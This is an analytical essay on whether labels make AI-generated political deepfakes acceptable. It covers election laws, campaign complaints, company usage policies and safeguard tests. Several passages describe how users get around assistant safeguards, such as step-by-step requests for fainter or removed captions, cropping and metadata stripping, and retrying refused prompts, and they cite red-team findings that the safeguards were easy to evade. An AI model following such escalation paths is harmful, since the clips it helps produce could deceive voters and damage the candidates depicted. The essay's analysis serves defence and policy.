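The share of AI ads with a disclaimer nearly halved in five months, but this may reflect a change in how the Wesleyan Media Project found the ads rather than campaigns becoming less honest. In May, the project followed news reports, looked out for deepfakes and searched for AI disclaimers, and that last method favors ads that have them (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By September, its coders were also flagging ads that looked AI-made, which would bring in more without a disclaimer (*At Least $80 Million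 Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). The true share is probably lower still, since unlabeled ads with subtle AI footage may escape notice.

The tallies also do not measure how many campaigns broke the law. Some of the ads ran only in states that require no notice, or before a state's law took effect. Others used AI for a generic shot such as a handshake, which many deepfake laws would not cover, and some were satire. Measuring compliance would require matching each ad to where and when it ran, then judging whether each state's definition covered it. The tallies do show that most campaigns don't label AI ads unless they have to, as one would expect from the research on how disclaimers hurt an ad's sponsor.

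### Complaints in New York and Oregon

Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, was subject to a disclosure law but labeled only some of his AI ads. Hughes (2026) reports in *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* that Newsday identified at least 17 videos with apparent AI content between 1 January and 17 July. They showed his opponent, Governor Kathy Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as thieves, basketball players and "South Park" characters. Many disclosed the AI at the end, but some did not disclose it at all.

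On 10 August the state's Democratic chair, Jay Jacobs, complained to the Board of Elections and also objected that Blakeman was paying for the ads with public matching funds. New York requires a disclosure on "materially deceptive media" but exempts parody and satire. Blakeman's campaign had called its ads clear examples of satire, and that defense is plausible for a "South Park" version of Hochul.

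It is harder to apply to a 43-second ad that *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes. Realistic versions of Mamdani and Hochul introduce themselves while strolling through a sunny park, and the video looks like an ordinary campaign ad until a voiceover calls Hochul a "political delusion pill". The ad never mentions AI, but small text reading "paid for by Blakeman for New York" stays on the screen throughout, so the campaign could have displayed an AI label the same way.

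Oregon's 2024 law requires a disclosure only if a reasonable person would believe that the clip shows a real individual. The dispute over Jonathan Lockwood's AI campaign ads is about whether viewers could believe them. Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate in another district, asked for an investigation on 15 May, and the Secretary of State's office confirmed in July that it had opened one. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that a judge could fine Lockwood up to $10,000. Lockwood denies breaking the law and points to its exception for satire.

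His videos had no AI label, but hardly anyone could have mistaken them for real footage. In the one with the frightened children, which had more than 300,000 views, blood pours from the mouth of a winged goat statue. In another, Congresswoman Janelle Bynum wears an exaggerated McDonald's uniform and gives a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. Commenters quickly pointed out that the videos were AI-made. Oregon's law uses a definition close to the realism test that separates request A from request F, and Lockwood has a good case under that test.

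Oregon was also investigating whether a county commission candidate had used AI-generated images of herself in campaign materials. That case is closer to request D, and it could more easily be a violation, because a flattering picture of a candidate is easy to believe. A disclosure law with this definition can treat a harmless picture more strictly than a vicious cartoon. That is reasonable if the law's only purpose is to prevent mistakes about what is real, which is also the concern behind premise 1.

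The Oregon investigation also became public too late to help voters, after Lockwood had already lost his primary. A fine might deter future candidates, but it comes after people have watched the clip without a notice.

### What this means for the maker of the tool

American election laws mostly target whoever publishes or pays for a fake. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* explains that in most states the candidate shown can sue the ad's sponsor. Under the Texas law, a person commits an offense only if they both create the video and cause its distribution. A company whose assistant makes a clip for a user does not normally arrange its publication, and does not share the user's aim of winning an election.

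This gives premise 4, which assigns responsibility to the person who removes the label, less support than it seems to. Lawmakers have practical reasons to regulate advertisers, whose names are usually on the ads and who know where and when the ads will run. Those reasons have little to do with whether a toolmaker who could foresee the misuse shares the blame, and they do not apply to a user who wants to post the clip anonymously.

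A ban on production affects an assistant more directly. In South Korea, a user who asks for a realistic campaign clip in the last 90 days before an election may break the law as soon as the assistant makes it, even if nobody posts it. The company might escape liability because it has no campaign purpose, but it would still have helped a user commit a crime. Asia Business Daily reported that AI chatbot companies, including Scatter Lab, attended a 2025 meeting where the election commission explained the rules.

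The EU requires the toolmaker only to mark what its system generates. A company can comply by adding a watermark and metadata to the governor's fake confession, and Article 50 does not address whether it should make the confession.

Disclosure laws also leave that choice open. They specify the words an ad for California must carry, which is useful to an assistant, but a clip with the correct notice can still defame someone. The lack of a ban in most states doesn't show that lawmakers consider labeled fakes harmless. American courts have struck down broad restrictions on political speech, so a legislature may choose disclosure because it expects courts to strike down a ban. Companies don't face that constitutional limit when they set their own rules.

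An assistant also rarely knows enough to apply the law for the user. Suppose someone in Texas asks for a fake clip of the governor confessing and posts it the same day, 1 September, before the 30-day period begins. If they crop out the caption and post it again on 10 October, they may commit a crime with a clip that was lawful when the assistant made it. The assistant could ask where and when the clip will appear, but the answer would cover only the first post. Putting the strictest notice on every clip would satisfy most disclosure laws, but a campaign that published the clip in Minnesota without the governor's permission could still break the law.

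## What developers' usage policies allow

Election law leaves most decisions about the governor's captioned fake confession (request A) to the companies that run AI assistants. Each company's terms include a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its products. Breaking the policy is not in itself a crime, but the company can refuse a customer's requests or close their account.

A usage policy binds the user, but whether the assistant refuses a request depends on how the company trained it and on filters that check requests and results. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, states that running into a filter "does not by itself indicate a violation". Likewise, a user whose request succeeds may still have broken the rules.

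OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published a direct answer on whether labeling a synthetic clip of a political figure makes it acceptable. Their rules depend on whether a clip deceives, whether the person shown agreed to it, whether it is campaign material and, occasionally, who the person is. A label can keep a clip from deceiving viewers, but it doesn't change whether the clip is campaign material.

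### Rules against deception

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the most favorable to labels. It forbids "impersonating an individual (living or dead) without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Users break this rule only if they leave out the disclosure and mean to deceive, so a user who keeps a caption on the governor's confession throughout seems to meet neither condition. Like the argument for labels, the rule treats deception as the wrong and disclosure as the remedy.

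But Google does not define "explicit disclosure". The parody of Kamala Harris had a notice in its title but none in the video, and the NRSC's Talarico ad had a caption that a forensics expert missed. The makers of both could say they had disclosed the AI. Google last changed the policy in December 2024 and has since enabled its assistant to make talking clips from a few photos.

The same policy bans misleading claims about democratic processes, again only if the user means to deceive. It also bans content that facilitates "the insulting of others", without mentioning deception or disclosure. Applied literally, that rule would prohibit most political comedy, including the governor's musical sketch in request B. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harm. A teacher who wants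 a fake for a lesson (request E) or a comedian might qualify, but neither could know in advance.

Anthropic's policy addresses the captioned confession more directly but is harder to interpret. Its section on democratic processes forbids content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official, "including fabricated statements, endorsements, or synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic". The phrase "not disclosed as synthetic" may apply only to synthetic media, in which case the governor's confession is a fabricated statement and Anthropic forbids it with or without a caption. But all three items are examples of content that *falsely appears* to come from someone, and a clip whose caption everyone reads doesn't appear to come from the governor. This second reading seems more natural, and under it this rule doesn't forbid request A.

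The next rule in the section forbids "false or misleading information" about candidates in political contexts and does not mention disclosure. A novel about a corrupt governor isn't false information, because nobody presents it as information, and a caption arguably makes the confession fiction too. Viewers may not treat it that way, though. Many people who had read a warning about John Carter's fake confession, and agreed that it was fake, still judged him guilty because of what he said in it. The rule could cover a captioned confession if "misleading" refers to what viewers end up believing, but not if it refers to what the clip is presented as.

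Anthropic also allows "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". That exception belongs to a rule against impersonation in the section on disinformation. The section on democratic processes doesn't repeat it, though Anthropic presumably means it to apply there too. "Clearly disclosed" could mean that satirists must add a notice like the one Judge Mendez thought would ruin the joke, or it could include jokes so absurd that they need no notice. "Fiction" is also broad, because anyone who asks for an invented confession can call it fiction.

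Anthropic's previous policy, from September 2025, depended more on the maker's purpose. It banned political content "designed to deceive or mislead voters, including synthetic media of political figures", and that rule did not mention disclosure. A cautious reader could have read it as banning every synthetic clip of a politician. The new wording gives the label an explicit role. This may only clarify the old rule, since Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revisions as clarifications of existing rules.

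Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two versions of the policy and found that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation, but now needs only to suspect one. That could matter to a user who offers to caption a clip and then asks how to crop the clip without leaving a trace.

### Consent and likeness

OpenAI's main rule on realistic fakes is among the privacy rules in its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November. It forbids using a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". A clip breaks this rule only if the person has not agreed to it and viewers could be confused. The candidate's own Spanish message in request D therefore passes because the candidate consented, and the cartoon in request F passes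 because nobody could mistake a drawing for a recording.

Whether OpenAI's rule allows Request A depends on what "could" means. If it refers only to the clip as the assistant delivers it, a large caption probably prevents the confusion. If it includes what is likely to happen afterwards, the caption may not be enough, because people crop clips and overlook notices. The user's intentions don't matter under either reading, though they do under Google's rule. De Ruiter, who also gives consent great weight, would say the governor's objection remains even if nobody is confused, but OpenAI's wording doesn't go that far.

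Other rules in the same policy ban defamation, deceit and impersonation without mentioning labels. A fake confession to bribery could easily be defamatory if viewers take it as a statement of fact. A caption makes that less likely if viewers read it, but it wouldn't help if the clip still led them to believe that the governor had taken money.

Until 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT generally refused to draw public figures. OpenAI began to allow it in March of that year. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behavior, explained that it was moving away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and focusing on preventing real-world harm. In July, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) let public figures opt out of being depicted by filling in a form. It also barred users from editing images or videos of any real person without that person's "explicit consent".

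These two rules treat similar clips differently. Someone who uploaded a genuine interview with the governor and asked for new words in it would have needed the governor's consent, whatever the label, but someone who typed a description of the same interview would not have, unless the governor had filled in the form. The distinction makes some sense because an edited interview gains credibility from a real event and may be harder to disprove, but a viewer who sees only the finished clip can't tell which method the maker used.

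The opt-out form gave politicians something close to the veto that critics of de Ruiter's account worry about, because it depended only on who was depicted and a label could not override it. A governor who opted out to prevent fake confessions would also have prevented sympathetic portraits and satire. Politicians had to opt out themselves, and candidates for minor offices, who may be the most vulnerable to a fake, are the least likely to know that such a form exists.

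Google's documents are less consistent about consent. Its policy forbids using personal data or biometrics without consent only where the law requires consent. A Google help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists "using someone's image without their consent" among the privacy violations that Google's automated systems and human reviewers look for, with no reference to the law. A captioned confession could comply with Google's impersonation rule and still look like a violation to a reviewer using that list.

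### Martin Luther King Jr. and Sora

The clearest case of a company acting on an objection other than deception involved Martin Luther King Jr. rather than a living politician. After OpenAI released its Sora 2 video app at the end of September 2025, users made clips of dead celebrities, including King, Robin Williams and Stephen Hawking, and some clips showed them making racist remarks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that King's daughter Bernice called the videos "demeaning, disjointed". On 16 October, OpenAI and the King estate jointly announced that the company was pausing the use of his likeness.

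Bernice King objected to how strangers were using her father's face, so a bigger or clearer label would not have answered her complaint. Clips from the app already had a visible logo, and almost everyone who recognized Martin Luther King Jr. knew that he had died in 1968.

OpenAI recognized free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but it said that public figures or their families should have final control over the figures' likenesses, and that estates could ask it to block a person's likeness. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* notes that the likenesses of other famous historical figures were still available. Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear how OpenAI would decide who counted as a public or historical figure.

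In her reply, Bernice King wrote that many of the clips "never rose to the level of free speech", and pointed out that her father was not an elected official and that his image was not in the public domain. Her point about elected office implies that an elected official would have a weaker claim, which is also the usual reply to objections based on consent. OpenAI's statement doesn't distinguish between elected officials and other people. Read literally, it would give a sitting governor as much control over both parodies and fake confessions as her father's estate has.

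Living people had more protection on Sora from the start. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* mentions a ban on videos of living public figures, though people could agree to appear, as the boxer and influencer Jake Paul did. Users then made clips of him confronted by police over a fake hit-and-run. This ban was imperfect too, and the actor Bryan Cranston complained to the actors' union. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted OpenAI's promise that all artists, performers and individuals would be able to decide "how and whether they can be simulated", which presumably covers members of Congress.

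Now that the Sora app is gone, the written rule on likeness in OpenAI's usage policies covers developers' use of its model. That rule requires consent only if a clip could confuse people. A sketch of King that nobody could mistake for footage would not break it, even if the sketch were as demeaning as the ones that led to the pause. His estate would have to rely on the company's statement or a separate rule, such as the ban on harassment.

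An earlier OpenAI decision involved a politician and came closer to the labeled case. In January 2024 the company removed a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman then running against Joe Biden for the party's presidential nomination. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* quotes a spokesperson who cited rules against political campaigning and against impersonating someone without consent. The bot told users that it was not the real Phillips, according to The Washington Post's report at the time, but this did not prevent the removal. However, the impersonation rule did not yet include the condition about confusing authenticity, and the ban on campaigning alone would have justified the removal.

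Some companies have blocked particular people instead of writing a general rule. In 2024 the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs introduced "no-go voices", which its software was meant to recognize and refuse to copy, beginning with candidates for US president and UK prime minister. With a block like this, nobody has to judge a user's intentions or whether a label is adequate. But it also stops a campaign from cloning its own candidate's voice with consent, unless the company makes an exception. A short list of national leaders would also not include most governors.

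### Rules against campaign use

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that explains the campaigning ban in its usage policies, says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That purpose has little to do with preventing deception. The page forbids making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers text, audio and images, even when the advocacy is only implied. It applies to all users, from private supporters to official campaigns.

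For example, campaigns may use OpenAI's tools to summarize polls, plan events, write internal memos, or help a person draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use the tools to produce campaign emails or robocalls, decide which voters should get which message, or run a public chatbot. OpenAI also bans fake endorsements, testimonials, and voter letters, "deceptive synthetic media", and other kinds of astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

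A caption could take a clip out of the category of *deceptive* synthetic media, but it would make no difference under OpenAI's rule on scale, which applies equally to honest messages. OpenAI gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled". It advises campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts messaging at scale or automates its distribution. One user who makes one captioned fake confession is probably not doing that, even if the clip later reaches ten million people, but someone who makes a new fake of the governor every day might be. The rule seems to concern how much a user produces rather than the size of the audience, which on social media depends more on luck and algorithms.

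OpenAI's rule on campaigning may forbid the candidate's Spanish message, even though the candidate approved the words, consented to the voice and is willing to label the result. A cloned voice is not a person delivering a speech, and a version for Spanish-speaking voters looks like the segmented campaign messages that OpenAI forbids distributing "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". The campaign could argue that translation is a form of accessibility, which OpenAI allows, or that a single recording isn't scaled. If those arguments failed, the rule would forbid the most honest of the six requests, yet it might not cover a private user's fake confession. That would be odd if the rule were meant to prevent deception, but OpenAI gives a different purpose.

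Midjourney, an image generator, has a broader rule. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes its policy as banning pictures made for campaigns or meant to "influence the outcome of an election". Under this wording, neither a label nor a cartoon style would exempt an image. A campaign could not use Midjourney even for a flattering drawing of its own candidate, and a private person's satire might also count as an attempt to influence an election. Midjourney also forbids images made to spread misinformation or deceive anyone, and a label might matter under that rule.

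Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Rijo found that the new version of its usage policy drops the ban on personalized vote or campaign targeting based on people's profiles. Users still may not send voters automated messages or calls at scale that conceal their artificial origin, so a robocall campaign in a candidate's cloned voice would have to disclose that it is artificial. Rijo also noticed that the previous version classed automatically generated content for publication as high-risk and required human review and disclosure of the AI, a category the new version omits. Anthropic has therefore stopped requiring a label on much ordinary published text but has added disclosure to its rule on synthetic media that seems to come from candidates.

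The table compares these rules and shows whether a clear label would change the answer for a realistic clip of a politician.

| Company | Deception | No consent | Campaign use | Particular people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Bans deceit, impersonation and deceptive synthetic media. A label may help. | Bans likenesses that could confuse authenticity. Undecided with a label. | Bans scaled messaging, labeled or not. | Let public figures opt out under its 2025 rules, labeled or not. |
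| Anthropic | Bans synthetic media of candidates that is not disclosed. Undecided for a labeled fake confession. | No general rule on likeness. | Bans mass messages to voters that hide their AI origin. A label solves this. | No rule. |
| Google | Bans undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive. A label solves this. | Bans using personal data without consent where the law requires it. A label makes no difference. | No rule. | No rule. |
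| Midjourney | Bans misleading images. Undecided with a label. | None in the rules ConductAtlas quotes. | Bans campaign images, labeled or not. | None in the rules ConductAtlas quotes. |

A label is enough to satisfy the rule in only two cells of the table, and each of those companies has at least one other rule that could still prohibit the same clip. The companies' policies also differ more on campaigns than on deception. For example, a campaign's labeled cartoon of its opponent could break Midjourney's rules, while Google and Anthropic have no obvious reason to forbid it.

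### An assistant that writes but does not film

Anthropic wrote about its work on the 2024 elections that Claude produced only text, "eliminating the threat of deepfakes". But a text model can write a governor's confession for a deepfake, and a program that sends the script to a voice-cloning system, such as the one Alibaba released for anyone to download, and matches the sound to a video. Anthropic's policy covers this kind of help. It applies to developers as well as people who chat with Claude, and to whatever agents do through connected tools. An agent that ordered the clip from another company's video generator would be under the same rules as if it had made the clip itself.

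The words "fabricated statements" also cover a script with no video. But a fake confession in a script is hard to distinguish from ordinary fiction. Screenwriters often invent confessions for governors, and a scene with a title and stage directions does not mislead readers. The concern is what the user does with the script, which Claude may never learn. If a user names a real governor, asks for words that sound like that governor and says the result will go into a voice generator, Claude has enough information to treat the script as part of a deepfake.

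A caption is a weaker safeguard when it comes from Claude than when it comes from an assistant that makes video. Claude can write "This never happened" into the script, or write code that prints those words on every frame, but the user runs the code and can delete the line. Claude also contributes less than the software that produces the face and voice, which most users could not make alone. Anyone can type a sentence in which a governor admits to taking money, so refusing to write it prevents very little.

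Anthropic forbids using its products to get around the guardrails or terms of other services. A user would probably break this rule by asking Claude for a program to crop the caption and strip the metadata from the governor's clip so that a platform would not label it. Asking for a general tool to crop videos for phone screens would not break it, though the commands could be nearly identical. The only difference would be the stated purpose or the context.

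Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) described the rules more broadly than the current policy does. It said people could not use Claude to "create fake digital content to influence political discourse", with no exception for labeled fakes, so the wording also covers labeled political parody. The sentence summarized the older policy and deserves limited weight, but it shows how easily a short description can lose the distinction between labeled and unlabeled fakes, which matters to satirists.

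### Cartoons as a substitute

In October 2026, OpenAI updated its election safeguards so that ChatGPT makes some election images look like cartoons instead of photographs, an approach not found in any of the policies above. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, reported that this applies to images that contain election interference or anything meant to make people less likely to vote. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce the risk that "an imagined scene is mistaken for documentary evidence" while still allowing illustrations and social commentary.

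In effect, this turns a request like A into a request like F, which cropping can't undo. OpenAI already adds metadata and an invisible watermark to its images, so it apparently doesn't expect those marks to prevent every mistake. That is a point against premise 3 from a company that knows a lot about how people use its tools. It doesn't show that OpenAI considers large visible captions inadequate, since ChatGPT adds one only if the user asks.

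The restriction is narrow. A fake picture of a man burning ballots would count as election interference, but a picture of the governor accepting an envelope of cash might not, because the accusation is about corruption, not voting. The measure also concerns images, and the confession is a video. Restyling a picture as a cartoon also leaves any false accusation in it.

Pearl thought the idea was a genuine attempt to balance free speech against recklessness. OpenAI had described it as a "layer of friction", but Pearl called it "not a very thick layer". The article opens with a watermarked picture that Gizmodo made with ChatGPT, showing someone destroying ballots.

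### What happens when people test the tools

Companies' own tests give reassuring results. In April 2026 Anthropic reported testing its models on 600 prompts about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8 percent). The models did less well in longer simulated conversations in which someone tried step by step to run an influence operation, with fake personas and fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 percent.

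The difference between these results suggests that requests are easier to judge when they are made all at once. A user who wants an uncaptioned confession can ask for a captioned one and then request small changes, such as a fainter caption, a tighter crop, and a version with no caption "for the archive". Each change may look harmless. The 600 prompts are also sorted into harmful and legitimate, and request A is difficult because reasonable people would disagree about which group it belongs in. A score near 100 percent on clear cases is weak evidence of how a model would handle it.

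Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002 percent, which would be about five, included requests that broke the company's election rules. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published on 3 December, described misuse as rare, although politics came up in about 10 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day. Most people who want a deepfake would go to a tool that makes video, so these numbers are better evidence about Claude's users than about the demand for fakes.

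Outsiders who tested image generators found much weaker protection. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. A voter who receives the governor's confession without its caption and asks a chatbot whether it is real may therefore not get a reliable answer.

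In October the center repeated its spring disinformation tests on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle 2026) found real safety improvements at only one company. A month earlier, *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris 2026) had tested six popular models and found that users could easily get around the safeguards. The midterms were weeks away by then, and companies had known for two years that people would try this.

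The figure closest to the governor's case comes from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. Its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published in October, reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. OpenAI's policies forbid deceit, defamation and election interference, so the tool was much more permissive than the written rules. The test used still pictures, and a video generator might do better or worse.

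| Test | When | What testers tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 600 prompts | Reported April 2026 | Harmful and legitimate requests about elections, in text | 99.8% to 100% handled appropriately |
| Anthropic, simulated influence operations | Reported April 2026 | Conversations over several turns | 90% to 94% handled appropriately |
| Norden and Harris | Reported September 2026 | Election safeguards of six models | Safeguards easy to get around |
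| Ahmed and Doyle | October 2026 | Disinformation requests to six image generators | Real improvement at one company |
| NewsGuard | October 2026 | False claims about midterm candidates, as images | Images produced in 80% of cases |

Anthropic's results and NewsGuard's are not directly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own text models on its own prompts and counted correct help with legitimate requests as well as correct refusals, while NewsGuard set out to get false pictures. Even so, a tool that produces most of the false pictures people ask for would presumably produce captioned ones too. Its users don't need to offer a caption, so the question of whether one makes request A acceptable never arises for them.

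Refusals have also been inconsistent over time. In the last three months of the 2024 presidential campaign, three prominent image generators differed widely in which prompts about candidates they blocked, and almost no prompt was blocked every week. Stability AI allowed nearly all prompts featuring political figures until two weeks before the vote, when its handling of them suddenly changed. Users who were refused could often succeed by trying again later or using another generator.

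xAI's Grok shows what a permissive tool looks like in a real campaign. Derrick Van Orden's videos of Rebecca Cooke came out of it with no caption for anyone to remove.

### Enforcement after the clip leaves

Companies can also act after their products are misused. *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) describes OpenAI's effort to catch misuse of its products and rogue behavior by its models. Earlier in October, the company had reported stopping Iranian operatives who tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, attributed to seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions in 2024, including warnings and some bans for repeat offenders.

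This kind of monitoring works much better against organized operations, which leave a pattern across many requests, than against a single labeled clip. The request for the governor's confession looks the same to OpenAI whether the user plans to keep the caption or crop it out later in another program, and the company doesn't see what happens there.

OpenAI's 2025 rules on images and video do cover the cropping. They forbid users to mislead others, including by "taking steps to obscure or hide the use of AI technology". Much as premise 4 does, this makes a user who removes the caption responsible, even if the original clip complied with the rules. But the penalty is the loss of an account, so it applies only to customers. A stranger who finds the captioned confession on social media, crops it and reposts it may have no account and may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

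## Rival rules applied to the same requests

OpenAI's rules don't specify whether the company that made the governor's synthetic confession shares the blame when someone crops out the caption. Under Premise 4, the person who cropped it out is responsible and the assistant is not.

Someone who crops out "AI-generated" and posts the clip as a leak is lying to voters. But that doesn't clear the assistant that made the clip, because others can share responsibility even when one person is fully to blame. A burglar is fully to blame for a burglary, but the tenants can still blame the caretaker who left the door open.

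### What the maker can foresee

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio takes it as obvious that nobody is responsible for effects they could not have foreseen. A company that runs an assistant can't use that excuse if someone removes its labels, because people have already removed the logo from Sora's videos.

Foreseeable misuse is a stronger reason to refuse a synthetic clip of a politician than to stop selling knives. Knife companies know that a few of their knives will be used in stabbings, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop selling them. But a knife that couldn't cut a person couldn't cut bread either, whereas a user who wants to mock the governor can do it with a cartoon. The misuser also contributes less to the harm, because a stabber does nearly all the work of a stabbing, while someone who crops out a caption spends a few seconds on a clip whose face, voice and words the assistant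 has already produced.

So the maker's share of the responsibility depends heavily on what the media conveys without its caption, which is why an assistant is much more responsible in request A than in request D, the candidate's own Spanish message.

The number of people an assistant serves also seems to count against letting it make labeled fakes of political figures. Suppose that 2 percent (an invented figure) of users who get a captioned fake confession later post it without the caption. A freelance video editor who makes one such clip can reasonably expect the caption to stay. If an assistant makes *n* of them, the chance that at least one loses its caption is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 98 percent after 200 clips.

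A defender of making these clips can answer that a large number of users multiplies the good along with the harm. Let *b* be what a realistic captioned clip adds over the best substitute, *q* the chance that someone removes the caption and posts the clip, and *h* the harm if they do. Making *n* clips is worthwhile if *nb* > *nqh*, and *n* cancels out. This reply is right as far as it goes, since scale can't make a harmless kind of clip harmful. But scale does mean that the company can't defend a clip by saying that the particular user seemed honest. A good cartoon also makes *b* smaller, because *b* measures only what the realistic version adds.

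### "Someone else will make it"

One argument for producing the governor's confession is that several other tools would do so, some without any caption. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, made the same argument about arms exports in July 2002, saying that if Britain stopped, someone else would supply the weapons. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes him and argues that even moral theories concerned only with consequences can't justify this reasoning.

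That is too strong. Someone who cares about consequences has to compare what happens if they act with what happens if they don't, and sometimes the outcomes are nearly the same. MacAskill (2014) defends this kind of comparison for choosing a career, and argues that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration. Similarly, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) found in *If not me, then who?* that people hold someone less responsible the more easily another person could have taken their place. But people could be wrong to assign responsibility this way. Sartorio argues that we can be responsible even for things we don't cause, and if so, showing that the clip would have existed anyway doesn't clear the assistant of responsibility.

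The argument that users can easily get the same clip elsewhere also gives the assistant no reason to make it. If the clip is that easy to get, the assistant does little harm by making it, but the user loses equally little when the assistant refuses. Availability elsewhere reduces both the harm and the benefit of making the clip, much as scale increases both.

A better version of the argument is that the clip a refused user gets elsewhere would be worse. An assistant that makes the confession clip can add a large caption and a watermark, while a user it turns away may end up with an unmarked clip from Grok. If the unmarked clip does three times the net harm of the captioned one, refusing helps only if fewer than one in three refused users get the clip elsewhere.

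But the ratio is probably nearer to one than to three, because a user who wants a caption can add one to the other tool's clip in a minute, and a user who meant to crop it out would have posted an unmarked clip either way. The argument is strongest for people who would have left a caption alone but wouldn't bother to add one, and there may be quite a few of them.

The closest evidence on how many refused users go elsewhere comes from *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of the tools people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filters that blocked explicit content and celebrity names, and the researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make such images of particular people. That August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, with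 a filter that users could easily switch off, and its derivatives became effective tools for making such images.

This history supports both sides. Despite OpenAI's caution, the images were circulating within half a year. But the abuse depended on a handful of models. When the researchers counted mentions of ten downloadable video generators in adult forums on Reddit, two of them accounted for about 86 percent. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that obstacles meaningfully reduce harm even if they can't prevent it.

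The lesson applies only partly to elections. Each intimate image harms the person in it, so stopping half of the makers prevents roughly half of the harm. But a single unlabeled fake confession can reach millions of voters, and a campaign operative who wants one will download a model to make it. Refusals probably do more to protect a school board candidate from a bored neighbor than to protect a governor from a professional opponent.

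Therefore, only the weaker version of premise 4 holds, under which the maker is still partly to blame. An assistant needs a way to decide which clips make the maker's share of the blame too large.

### Four rules

- Rule 1: Make any clip, provided it carries a clear on-screen label.
- Rule 2: Refuse realistic depictions of living political figures, labeled or not.
- Rule 3: Require a label, and also ask whether the person shown has agreed, what factual claim the clip makes and how near an election is.
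- Rule 4: Allow ridicule, and refuse realistic false claims of fact.

**Rule 1** makes the assistant's behavior the easiest to predict, and the assistant never has to judge whether a politician is corrupt or a joke is funny. Most state laws on political deepfakes take roughly this approach. The rule also keeps people on tools that mark their output. In *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, which is mainly about AI text, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) say such marks appeal as a way to reduce risk without more interventionist measures. They think watermarks are better at showing how synthetic content affects the media as a whole than at reliably identifying single items. Making clips openly and marking them all would therefore help researchers, but not a voter who has just watched a synthetic clip of the governor confessing.

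The best thing about Rule 2 is that users can't bargain their way from a captioned confession to an uncaptioned one by asking for small changes, because the assistant never makes the first clip. For the same reason, there is no caption to crop out. The rule protects the governor's control of their own face, which matters to de Ruiter, and still lets users say anything about the governor in a drawing, a script or a narrated ad. South Korea's ban in the last 90 days of a campaign comes close to this rule, as did Sora's block on living public figures.

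Rule 3 needs some filling in because its three questions can give different answers. In a sensible version, the assistant refuses if the clip makes a false and damaging claim about someone who hasn't agreed to it. If the claim is true or harmless but consent is missing, the assistant makes the clip with a label and becomes stricter as the vote approaches. The rule's strength is that it is based on what makes clips harmful. Lawmakers have adopted parts of it, with consent as the deciding factor in Minnesota and closeness to the election in Texas. Its weakness is that the assistant must take the user's word for nearly everything.

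Rule 4 follows the Supreme Court's ruling in Hustler v. Falwell, which required public figures to tolerate ridicule but not knowing falsehoods presented as fact. The free-speech group FIRE defends a position close to Rule 4, or perhaps closer to Rule 1, when it warns that laws against political deepfakes let governments censor lawful dissent, criticism and satire. FIRE is objecting to government power, but a company's refusal can also keep a comedian from making a sketch.

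### What each rule decides

| Request | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: realistic confession to a bribe | Yes | No | No | No |
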